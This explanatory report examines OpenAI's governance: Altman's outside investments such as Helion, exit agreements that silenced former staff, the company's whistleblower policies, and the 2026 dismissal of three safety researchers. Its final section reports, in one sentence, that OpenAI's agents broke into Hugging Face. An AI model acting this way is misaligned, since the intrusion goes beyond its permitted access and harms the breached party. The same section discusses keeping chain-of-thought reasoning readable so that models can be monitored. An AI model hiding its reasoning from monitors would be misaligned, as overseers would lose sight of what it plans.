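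Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has a direct stake in OpenAI that was worth nearly $30 billion in 2026. The House Oversight Committee (2026) noted that he also holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. His share of the fund would make him a poor substitute for Altman in any decision that affects its value, even though the president is an obvious person to take over when the chief executive recuses himself.

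### What OpenAI has revealed about the policy

OpenAI has not published its conflict-of-interest policy, but the nonprofit's tax returns describe how it works. In the return for 2021, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit's secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, describes a stronger procedure. Directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts, fill in a disclosure form each year and confirm that they comply with the policy. The board's audit committee, which consists only of independent directors, oversees the process. Because the committee can read the forms and ask questions, this procedure relies less than a yearly reminder does on people recognising their own conflicts.

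The return doesn't explain how large a holding must be to count, or whether an executive may propose a deal with a company he partly owns. OpenAI wrote that no documents, including the policy, were available to the public "except as required by law".

OpenAI also reported in the nonprofit's tax return that the nonprofit had done no business in 2024 with its officers or directors, or with firms they controlled under a 35 per cent ownership test. This reveals little about Altman's investments, because the return doesn't cover the subsidiaries that run the business. His share of Helion was also probably below 35 per cent.

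### Helion, from the first investment to the power deal

Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman testified that he first invested in 2015, though Mint dates his shareholding to 2014. In 2021 he put in $375 million, his largest single investment until then. He sat on Helion's board. OpenAI had no deal with Helion at this stage, so his only obligation was to disclose the stake. It is unclear exactly what he told OpenAI's directors about it, but some who dismissed him in 2023 felt he had disclosed too little about his start-ups for them to judge how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

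In late 2022 Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and, by his own testimony, vouched for it as a good deal. According to Exame's *Musk x Altman* (2026), he asked the board to assess Helion independently. That left the decision with the directors, but Altman was recommending a company in which he was one of the largest investors.

In 2024, Helion signed its first agreement to supply OpenAI with future energy. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. His reported testimony does not identify who decided for OpenAI in his place. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese summary of American press reports, describes the agreement as non-binding. It also reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and close associate of Musk, criticised the agreement in court on the grounds that fusion was purely speculative.

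OpenAI did not take part in Helion's next funding round, announced in January 2025, which valued the company at $5.4 billion. Altman invested again. He also asked SoftBank to invest while it was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally. SoftBank had an obvious reason to want Altman's goodwill, but recusal at OpenAI could not have covered his request, because OpenAI had no decision to make about Helion.

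Helion then fell behind on its technical promises and began to run short of cash. It had said its seventh machine was on track to produce more electricity than it consumed in 2024, but it missed that date. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a new Helion round of up to $1 billion, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. OpenAI employees who assessed the request doubted that Helion's technology was viable, and OpenAI refused. Mint reports that Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion, so he appears to have proposed the investment but left the decision to others.

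The price mattered far more to Altman than to OpenAI. A stake worth $1.7 billion in a company valued at $5.4 billion suggests that he owned about 31.5 per cent. At a valuation of $35 billion, the same share would have been worth about $11 billion. Wallstreetcn reports that his stake in a later round was worth at least $4.1 billion at a valuation of $15.5 billion. That implies a share of about 26.5 per cent, which would have been worth $9.3 billion at the $35 billion valuation.

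The round would therefore have added between $7.6 billion and $9.3 billion to Altman's wealth on paper, or $15 to $19 for every dollar OpenAI put in. OpenAI would have received less than 1.5 per cent of Helion. These are rough estimates. New shares would have diluted Altman's holding slightly, and he could not easily have sold at that price. But the estimates show why, in a proper review, the directors would have needed to consider how the price benefited Altman as well as how much OpenAI was investing.

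OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but later agreed to a power deal that gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, about as much power as 25 Hoover Dams generate. It isn't publicly clear who approved the deal. Because it was only a right to buy, the deal may have cost OpenAI little, but Helion could use it to raise money and cited it in talks with investors.

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 but kept his shares. He said that Helion and OpenAI were starting to explore working together at significant scale, and "it is difficult for me to be on both boards". Helion cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a $15 billion valuation, in a round led by Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI. Altman's stake was worth about $5 billion to $6 billion less at that valuation than at the proposed $35 billion.

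### The case for Altman

Altman's main defence is that other people made the decisions. Molo told the court that Altman had an "obvious conflict" when he led talks with Reddit over a content partnership, which the companies agreed to in May 2024. Altman replied, "We decided that the board would approve any final terms." He added that other people were in the room with him and called the arrangement a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal". According to Exame, he also said that other executives had led the negotiations.

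Board approval of the final terms is a serious safeguard. Directors could have rejected a price that favoured Reddit, and Delaware's section 144 legally protects a deal that informed, disinterested directors approve. But if Altman took part in the talks, the arrangement was looser than a strict recusal, because the negotiators had chosen the partner and shaped the deal before the final terms reached the board.

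OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion is better evidence in Altman's defence, because he was the company's chief executive, wanted the investment and had billions of dollars at stake. Helion also had a large customer besides OpenAI, since Microsoft has agreed to buy its electricity from 2028. This supports Altman's view that Helion is a credible supplier, although Microsoft is itself a major investor in OpenAI.

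Some of the conflicts are also small. Molo questioned Altman about a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, a company in which he held a stake worth $3.2 million. Wallstreetcn claims that the stake had grown more than sixfold by June 2026, which would make it worth roughly $20 million. Even that is about 0.5 per cent of Altman's net worth, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion. A sensible policy might require him to disclose such a stake but still let him discuss chips.

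OpenAI's leaders and largest investors have said they support Altman and credit him with the company's success. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said in a statement that he sees every day why Altman is "so uniquely qualified to be leading this company". The statement endorses Altman's performance but doesn't address how the board handled Helion or Reddit. OpenAI could answer the critics more directly with a detailed account of who reviewed each deal.

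### What recusal leaves untouched

Recusal keeps an executive out of the vote and sometimes the discussion, but it does not necessarily stop them from proposing the deal. OpenAI's staff would have been much less likely to consider a $500 million investment in Helion if the chief executive had not asked for it. OpenAI could spend that money in many other ways, so getting it to consider Helion at all is a considerable advantage for Helion's shareholders.

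Altman's approach to Stoke Space raises the same problem, because his husband had invested in the company through Hydrazine. Mint was the first to report this connection. In the summer of 2025, Altman asked whether Stoke wanted to work with OpenAI to build data centres in space. He proposed that OpenAI buy Stoke or become its controlling shareholder. That December, people close to OpenAI told the Journal that negotiations had stopped. Discussions of a rocket-launch agreement nevertheless continued in 2026. It is not publicly known whether Altman disclosed the investment to OpenAI's audit committee before approaching Stoke.

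A chief executive's strategy also affects which suppliers become valuable. If Altman persuades the board that OpenAI needs vast amounts of new electricity, companies such as Helion benefit even if he never mentions them. He may be right that OpenAI needs it. A recusal rule can't easily cover such decisions, because a chief executive who left every discussion of power, chips and data centres would be giving up much of his job. Wallstreetcn puts OpenAI's purchase commitments in these areas at $665 billion.

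Staff who assess a proposal from the chief executive also have reason to defer to him, because they know he can affect their careers whether or not he attends the meeting. The Helion proposal unnerved some OpenAI employees, and some stayed out of a Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their comments might end up in court. The doubts about Helion evidently got through anyway, since OpenAI refused. But directors depend on staff to put such doubts in writing, and a weaker objection, or one to a less controversial proposal, might not have reached them.

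A stricter policy could deal with some of this. It could require an executive who wants OpenAI to do business with a company he partly owns to take the idea to the audit committee before raising it with anyone else. The committee could appoint someone outside his line of management to look for alternatives and hire an outside expert to judge the price. The policy could also require him to report any approach he makes to OpenAI's investors on behalf of his own companies, which would cover the request to SoftBank.

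### What listed companies usually do

Listed companies mostly try to prevent such conflicts of interest. Their boards typically bar top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures, according to Mint, and pay them largely in shares so that they gain when the company does well. Independent directors review deals in which an executive has an interest, and the company must disclose the larger ones. The limits on outside stakes are customary rather than legally required, so boards can make exceptions for a founder they badly want to keep.

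OpenAI's independent audit committee and annual disclosure form resemble the usual arrangements for review. Unusually, though, Altman has kept very large outside holdings, receives no shares and doesn't have to tell the public about either. His base salary in 2024 was $65,638. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026), his only financial exposure to OpenAI is a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old Y Combinator investment.

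At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman said he did his work at OpenAI "because I love it". Having no equity in the company removes one reason for a chief executive to cut corners, since he gains almost nothing directly from a higher share price. It also means he loses almost nothing directly if OpenAI overpays another company that he partly owns.

Suppose OpenAI's chief executive owns 30 per cent of a supplier, and OpenAI overpays that supplier by $100 million. His share of the excess is $30 million, all of which he keeps if he owns none of OpenAI. If he owns 5 per cent of OpenAI, he bears $5 million of its loss and still gains $25 million. Shares in OpenAI would reduce the temptation, but they would remove it completely only if he owned at least as large a percentage of OpenAI as of the supplier.

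A large stake in OpenAI could discourage self-dealing in another way. At the company's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion. A scandal that cut OpenAI's value by 7 per cent would cost Altman more than his entire Helion stake was worth at the latest reported price, so he would have good reason to avoid even appearing to favour Helion.

Altman now regrets having no equity in OpenAI. In an interview published in October 2026, he told Vanity Fair that this had become a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. Ambition of this kind doesn't appear on a disclosure form, and owning shares would not remove it. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion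 Mistake?*, Brockman said at a later event that he had urged Altman to take equity, and Altman agreed that he should have listened.

### Congress, the states, the jury and the missing prospectus

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. Its chairman, James Comer, was investigating whether executives used nonprofit money to inflate the value of companies in which they had an interest. He asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May, a briefing on its audit committee's work and every conflict-of-interest policy it has had for directors and officers since 2015. If OpenAI complied in full, Congress has the text of these policies, which is not public.

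Comer made no finding of wrongdoing, and his letter relies on press reports, one of which it overstates. He wrote that the old board wanted Altman to step down because it knew so little about his investments, but the Journal had reported only that this contributed to his dismissal. The Helion proposal does fit the concern about inflated valuations, although OpenAI refused to invest.

On 12 May, the day Molo presented the list of holdings, ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's documents before any share offering. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions and demands close scrutiny". The SEC declined to comment. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, were not among the ten.

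Musk sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director, but the jury rejected his suit. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the jury could reject them without deciding whether each deal with Altman's companies complied with OpenAI's conflict policy. The jury did not find the investments unlawful, but its verdict does not show that OpenAI reviewed them well. The trial's most lasting result on this subject may be the list of Altman's holdings, which OpenAI had not volunteered.

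OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary papers for a share offering with the SEC in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). The filing could lead to closer scrutiny of Altman's investments, according to Chang (2026) in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*. A public prospectus would reveal more, because Item 404 would require it to describe OpenAI's deals with its executives and their companies. That would probably cover Helion but might not cover Cerebras, because owning less than 10 per cent of the other company does not by itself count as a material interest under the rule.

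Citing leaked figures from the confidential filing, Wallstreetcn reports that 45 per cent of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties. Much of that money went to investors such as Microsoft that also supply computing power, though Wallstreetcn presents the figure as part of a story about Altman's private gain. A published prospectus would let readers separate payments to such investors from deals with companies that Altman partly owns.

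By November 2026 OpenAI had published neither a prospectus nor its conflict policy. Altman had ruled out a listing that year, and the company raised private money instead. It received about $11 billion in early November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and was working with banks to raise more from wealthy individuals and retail investors. Small investors would be buying before OpenAI had to make the disclosures a listing requires, and they usually can't ask for details of Altman's holdings, as investors committing billions of dollars can.

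### Self-dealing and safety decisions

Most of this has little to do with whether OpenAI's models are safe. If OpenAI had invested $500 million in Helion and lost it all, its shareholders would have borne the loss, including roughly $130 million for the foundation, which owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI. That would matter to a charity, but it would not have made a dangerous model more likely to reach the public.

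The Helion power deal gives Altman some indirect financial interest in OpenAI's growth, even without shares in it. Helion's expected large sales depend on OpenAI needing enormous amounts of electricity by 2035, and a decision to develop AI much more slowly could reduce that need. The effect on a single release is probably tiny, because a month of extra testing would hardly change demand for electricity nine years later. It could matter more if the board were considering a long pause or a permanent limit on computing power.

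An ordinary conflict policy would probably not keep Altman out of a safety discussion that could affect Helion, a power company in which he has a stake, because the discussion would involve no transaction with Helion. A rule in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is more useful. It requires directors' safety decisions to serve only the mission, which, as worded, also bars them from considering a stake in a power company. But Altman would still take part, and his colleagues would have to judge whether Helion had influenced him.

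Toner's allegations suggest a more direct connection. According to Meyer, she said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" and did not mention that he owned the startup fund. If she is right, the same lack of candour weakened the board's oversight of both his finances and OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI said it was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues and pointed to the WilmerHale review, but its response does not establish whether the information was accurate.

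Giving Altman shares to reduce his incentive for self-dealing would also weaken safety by giving him another reason to launch early. In the earlier example, an extra month of testing costs the company $500 million. Altman now bears almost none of that directly, but he would bear $25 million if he owned 5 per cent of OpenAI. Brockman, whose stake was about 3.5 per cent of the company at its March 2026 valuation, would already bear about $18 million. Limiting Altman's outside holdings would reduce the self-dealing problem without adding this incentive.

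## OpenAI's exit agreements and its policy on raising concerns

Many OpenAI employees own equity in the company, and until May 2024 OpenAI could use that equity to keep them from criticising it after they left. The anonymous hotline it announced in March 2024 opened while its contracts still penalised former employees for such criticism. OpenAI has since dropped most of those terms and published a policy on raising concerns, which it rewrote in January 2026.

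### What departing employees had to sign

Start-up staff often accept lower salaries in return for equity that vests, or becomes theirs, gradually. They normally keep their vested equity when they leave. OpenAI, however, required departing employees to sign a release of legal claims and a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Those who refused, or who signed and then broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity.

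The agreement's terms were secret, and even acknowledging that it existed would break it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post quoting original reporting by the news site Vox. Signers could not tell former colleagues why they were silent, and those colleagues had no easy way to learn before resigning what OpenAI would ask of them.

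A letter in the exit papers gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units, as the blogger Hasnain noted, quoting Vox. But in two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One OpenAI representative told a departing employee that refusing "could impact your equity", as Dupré reported in *Leaked OpenAI Documents Show Sam Altman Was Clearly Aware*. Other documents let the company stop former employees from selling their units. That is a serious threat at an unlisted company, where staff usually depend on company-organised sales to turn equity into cash.

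### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in 2024 and would not sign the company's exit agreement. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He roughly estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

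If he had signed, he would have kept the money but given up the right to ever criticise OpenAI. He refused and kept that right, but he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined. He also wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. With a lifelong clause, people have to choose before they know what the company will do next, and most people with a family and a week to decide would probably take the money.

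Vox reported on the agreements in mid-May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Within about a week, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreements, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo no longer had to give up his equity.

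OpenAI's leaders had trouble explaining how the provision had lasted so long. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a letter that set out the condition, and Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave the company wide power to take back equity. Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents but not that he read them closely, so Dupré's headline goes further than the evidence. Still, the staff who handled departures knew about the threat and used it.

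The reversal left some restrictions in place. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said it now has non-disparagement clauses only where it and an employee have agreed not to criticise each other. It also said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, but not internal reports or reports to regulators.

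The same threat would be much stronger today. In October 2025 about 600 current and former employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each, according to CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, which is based on a Wall Street Journal report.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the leading AI companies. The signatories were seven former and four current OpenAI employees, and one former and one current Google DeepMind employee. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024).

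The signatories argued that governments oversee AI companies too weakly for the public to rely on them, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company that may be ignoring them. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much either, because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many AI risks are not yet illegal. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, summarised the letter's four requests to the companies:

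- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism;
- to create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators;
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against someone who goes public after the official channels have failed.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that rigorous debate was crucial and that the company was proud of its safety record.

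The signatories made few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from Kokotajlo in the press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft at first denied this but later admitted to the test in India that Altman had not mentioned to OpenAI's directors. Platformer suggested that the signatories may have said so little because of the agreements staff had signed.

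### The complaint to the SEC and the questions from Congress

In July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for such reports and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, including those with investors, according to The Star's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

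The SEC has treated the wording of an agreement as a violation even when the employer never acted on it, according to Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers. In 2023, the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for forbidding staff to disclose confidential information without an exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI therefore could not answer this complaint just by saying that it had never taken anyone's equity. A fine of that size would mean little to OpenAI, but a ruling would have served as a warning to other AI companies, which was one of the whistleblowers' stated aims.

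In a letter to Altman dated 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked which document would govern if OpenAI's staff handbook conflicted with an employment or severance agreement (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI had already told other senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, and that the handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency.

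A promise not to retaliate gives little protection to someone whose contract penalises speech. Suppose that in April 2024 an engineer with $2 million in vested units reported a danger through the new hotline, and OpenAI decided to do nothing. A promise in the handbook might have protected her job. But if she wanted to resign and warn the public, she would have had to refuse the exit agreement and risk the $2 million. The exit papers already contained the penalty, so nobody at OpenAI would have needed to retaliate. Her managers would also have had less reason to take her report seriously, knowing how much money she could lose by going public.

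The promise is also weaker in law than a signed agreement, which binds the employee unless a court or regulator sets it aside.

### The policies of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI (2024) published its three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, the first of its kind from a leading AI company. OpenAI (2026) replaced it with a 13-page version dated 12 January 2026. Both versions rely on the anonymous hotline, which OpenAI calls the Integrity Line. OpenAI told senators that it introduced the line in March 2024, but OpenAI (2026) gave the date as April when it announced the new policy.

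| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees, interns, agents and anyone else providing services; former employees where EU law requires |
| AI safety concerns | Breaches of law or company policy on safe development, testing or use | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Who receives reports | Managers, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | For misconduct, also Compliance and security investigators; for safety concerns, normal business channels, Compliance or the Integrity Line |
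| Who examines them | "Dedicated functions" for misconduct; the responsible team for business and policy decisions | Compliance, Employee Relations or security staff for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts for safety concerns |
| Anonymity | Through the Integrity Line, with a ban on trying to identify the reporter | Through the Integrity Line, with no company access to identifying metadata |
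| Deadlines | None | For misconduct, a target of 2 business days to acknowledge and normally 30 days to give an update; none for safety concerns |
| Feedback | At OpenAI's discretion, to people who give their names | For misconduct, the outcome as far as privacy and law allow; for safety concerns, notice that the review has ended |
| Reports about senior executives | No separate route, but some categories of concern go directly to the board's audit committee | No separate route; OpenAI may notify the audit committee of serious allegations |
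| Outside disclosure | Law-enforcing agencies | The same agencies, Congress and other authorised bodies, with no need to tell OpenAI first |
| Remedies | Discipline for people who retaliate | The same, with a possible check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after some cases close |

The most useful change is the separate category for AI safety concerns. Under the 2024 policy, if someone thought a launch was dangerous but could not point to a broken rule, the concern counted as one about a "business or policy decision". OpenAI referred such concerns to the team in charge of the subject, which could be the team the concern was about. Compliance now reviews AI safety concerns and can take them to senior leaders, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

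OpenAI also defines retaliation much more fully, to include reducing someone's responsibilities or deliberately isolating them, as well as dismissing or demoting them. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable, but a manager could easily use that exclusion to justify a bad review.

Some protections are weaker in the new policy. OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The new policy has no such ban, although it prevents the company from accessing the reporter's technical data. That may not protect the reporter's identity if only a few people knew the facts in the report. The 2024 policy also described a process for sending some categories of concern directly to the audit committee. Under the new one, OpenAI "may" notify the committee.

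Going to the press remains risky. The policy protects reports to authorities but not to journalists or the public, except in the European Union, where the law sometimes protects public disclosure. It also lists media leaks as misconduct that staff should report. OpenAI has therefore not met the letter's fourth request, though in the survey it described its protection for outside disclosures as "full". Safety work with outsiders can also be hard to distinguish from a breach of confidentiality. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a dispute over this distinction between OpenAI and three dismissed safety researchers, which was ongoing in October 2026.

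### A report about a skipped test

Suppose an engineer believes that her team skipped a test required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to launch a model on time. The launch is ten days away, and the team has broken no law. Her report could fall under either of the two procedures in OpenAI's policy on raising concerns.

The policy lists breaching the framework as an example of an AI safety concern, but it also lists an intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies as an example of misconduct. Which procedure applies therefore depends largely on why the team skipped the test. If a manager knew the test was compulsory and dropped it to save time, the misconduct procedure should apply. If the team forgot it, or honestly thought an earlier result was good enough, Compliance would probably treat the report as a safety concern. The 2024 policy listed breaches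 of safety policies as reportable misconduct without requiring intent, so the new wording seems narrower on this point.

OpenAI encourages employees to discuss a problem with their team first. They can also go to Compliance at any time or report the problem anonymously through the Integrity Line.

If Compliance treats the report as misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. OpenAI checks that the investigator has no conflict of interest. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether someone broke the policy, then discusses the findings with HR and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The engineer should normally get an update within 30 days, which could be 20 days after the launch.

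If Compliance treats the engineer's report as a safety concern, it asks subject experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The experts may close the matter if they find that a senior manager knew about the missing test and accepted the risk, or send the report to the Safety and Security Committee if they find that nobody had told the decision-makers. OpenAI describes this as a review rather than a formal investigation and sets no deadline. The engineer will learn that the review has ended, but OpenAI does not promise to tell her why.

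Neither procedure delays the launch automatically. Her best chance of a delay is to put the launch date at the top of the report, name the requirement she thinks the team broke, attach any evidence that the breach was deliberate, and ask Compliance to inform the committee immediately. If she disagrees with the result, the policy provides no appeal. She may report to a government agency without telling OpenAI, and the company promises not to retaliate. Whether the law would also protect her depends on the statute and on how serious the danger is.

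### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's critique

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit hosted by a German whistleblower-support group, reviewed the 2024 policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it was already preparing a revision. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. By then, Anthropic had published a narrower policy on breaches of its own safety rules.

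AIWI praised the new deadlines, but they appear only in the misconduct procedure. OpenAI still sets no deadline for responding to safety concerns that don't involve misconduct, and whistleblower laws tend to offer the least protection for these concerns.

AIWI's main remaining objection is that the policy does not establish how independent Compliance is from OpenAI's executives and its lawyers, who act for the company and not for the person reporting. OpenAI can reply that it checks for conflicts before each misconduct investigation. It also told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that the people handling reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. But neither power appears in the policy, and an investigator would find it hard to agree an outcome with "the appropriate manager" if the report concerned the chief executive. A rule sending every such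 report to an independent director would be a simple improvement.

In its critique, AIWI also found no binding language that would let an employee enforce the ban on retaliation beyond her existing legal rights. OpenAI can discipline the person who retaliated, but the policy does not entitle the victim to her job back, lost pay or an independent hearing. Outside the European Union, the policy also does not require OpenAI to get a reporter's consent before revealing her identity, though it limits the information to people who need it.

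Partly for these reasons, AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before making a serious report. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably raise a concern internally first, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going outside. If 95 per cent of all whistleblowers did so, internal reporters would be slightly under-represented among the cases. Seeing a lawyer is still sensible, since a mistake about which disclosures the law protects could be very expensive.

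### No published figures on use or results

OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on the number or outcomes of reports to the Integrity Line. Warren and Trahan asked for both by 22 August 2024, along with how many reports had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who reported. No public reply with those numbers appears to exist. AIWI also found nothing in the 2026 policy about measuring how well the system works or reporting on its use to the board, staff or public.

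The number of hotline reports alone would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the hotline. OpenAI could publish more useful figures without identifying anyone, such as how many safety concerns Compliance sent to the Safety and Security Committee, how long those referrals took, and how many people who gave their names when reporting still worked at the company a year later. It also isn't publicly known whether an employee's report led to either of the committee's two formal requests to delay a model.

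## Dismissals of safety staff at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for what it described as mishandling sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside experts. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation, but its confidentiality rules allow it to dismiss people who share secrets. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI was retaliating against the researchers or enforcing its confidentiality rules.

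### What the researchers were working on

The dispute grew partly out of a technical question. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a "chain of thought", which people can read for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged developers to keep the chain of thought readable. By the summer of 2026, AI company staff were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer while writing down less, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

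Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

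Korbak dealt with outsiders as part of his job. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, examine some internal records. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, and METR brought in Greenblatt as a contractor. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would get too little access. He talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

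Wang was better known for arguing that AI development should slow down so that safety research could catch up. She coined the term "pacing" for this, according to the researchers' later letter, reported by KJZZ. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing.

### From the leak inquiry to the November agreements

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too warned against a race towards models that people cannot monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak.

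Security staff called in several employees and asked the three researchers among them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI told reporters on 1 October that the employees, whom it did not name, had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". In a staff memo on 7 October, a research executive wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. The next day, the dismissed researchers published their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise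 to host outside safety assessors, keep its models monitorable, and let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field. They also asked for written rules on contact with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

On 9 October, OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals but said it agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, must keep models monitorable. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by late November.

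### The two accounts

OpenAI's fullest public explanation is its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduced. The researchers gave theirs in the letter, in posts on X and in interviews.

| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reason | They "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", more than once | They acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time |
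| Korbak | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals | OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Balesni | No separate public explanation | OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations; he denies sharing company secrets |
| Wang | Her access to an executive's email was not itself a problem | OpenAI told her the reason was that access; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |
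| Safety advocacy | It played no part | Korbak and Balesni believe it was the real reason |

OpenAI acknowledges the investigation and the dismissals, and says it did not approve the use of Signal. The letter and the researchers' earlier criticisms of OpenAI are public. Balesni's claim that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt is uncorroborated, as is OpenAI's claim of a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter covers. OpenAI has not published the rules it says the researchers broke, its findings, or a description of the information it believes they mishandled. The researchers say they never received a written explanation.

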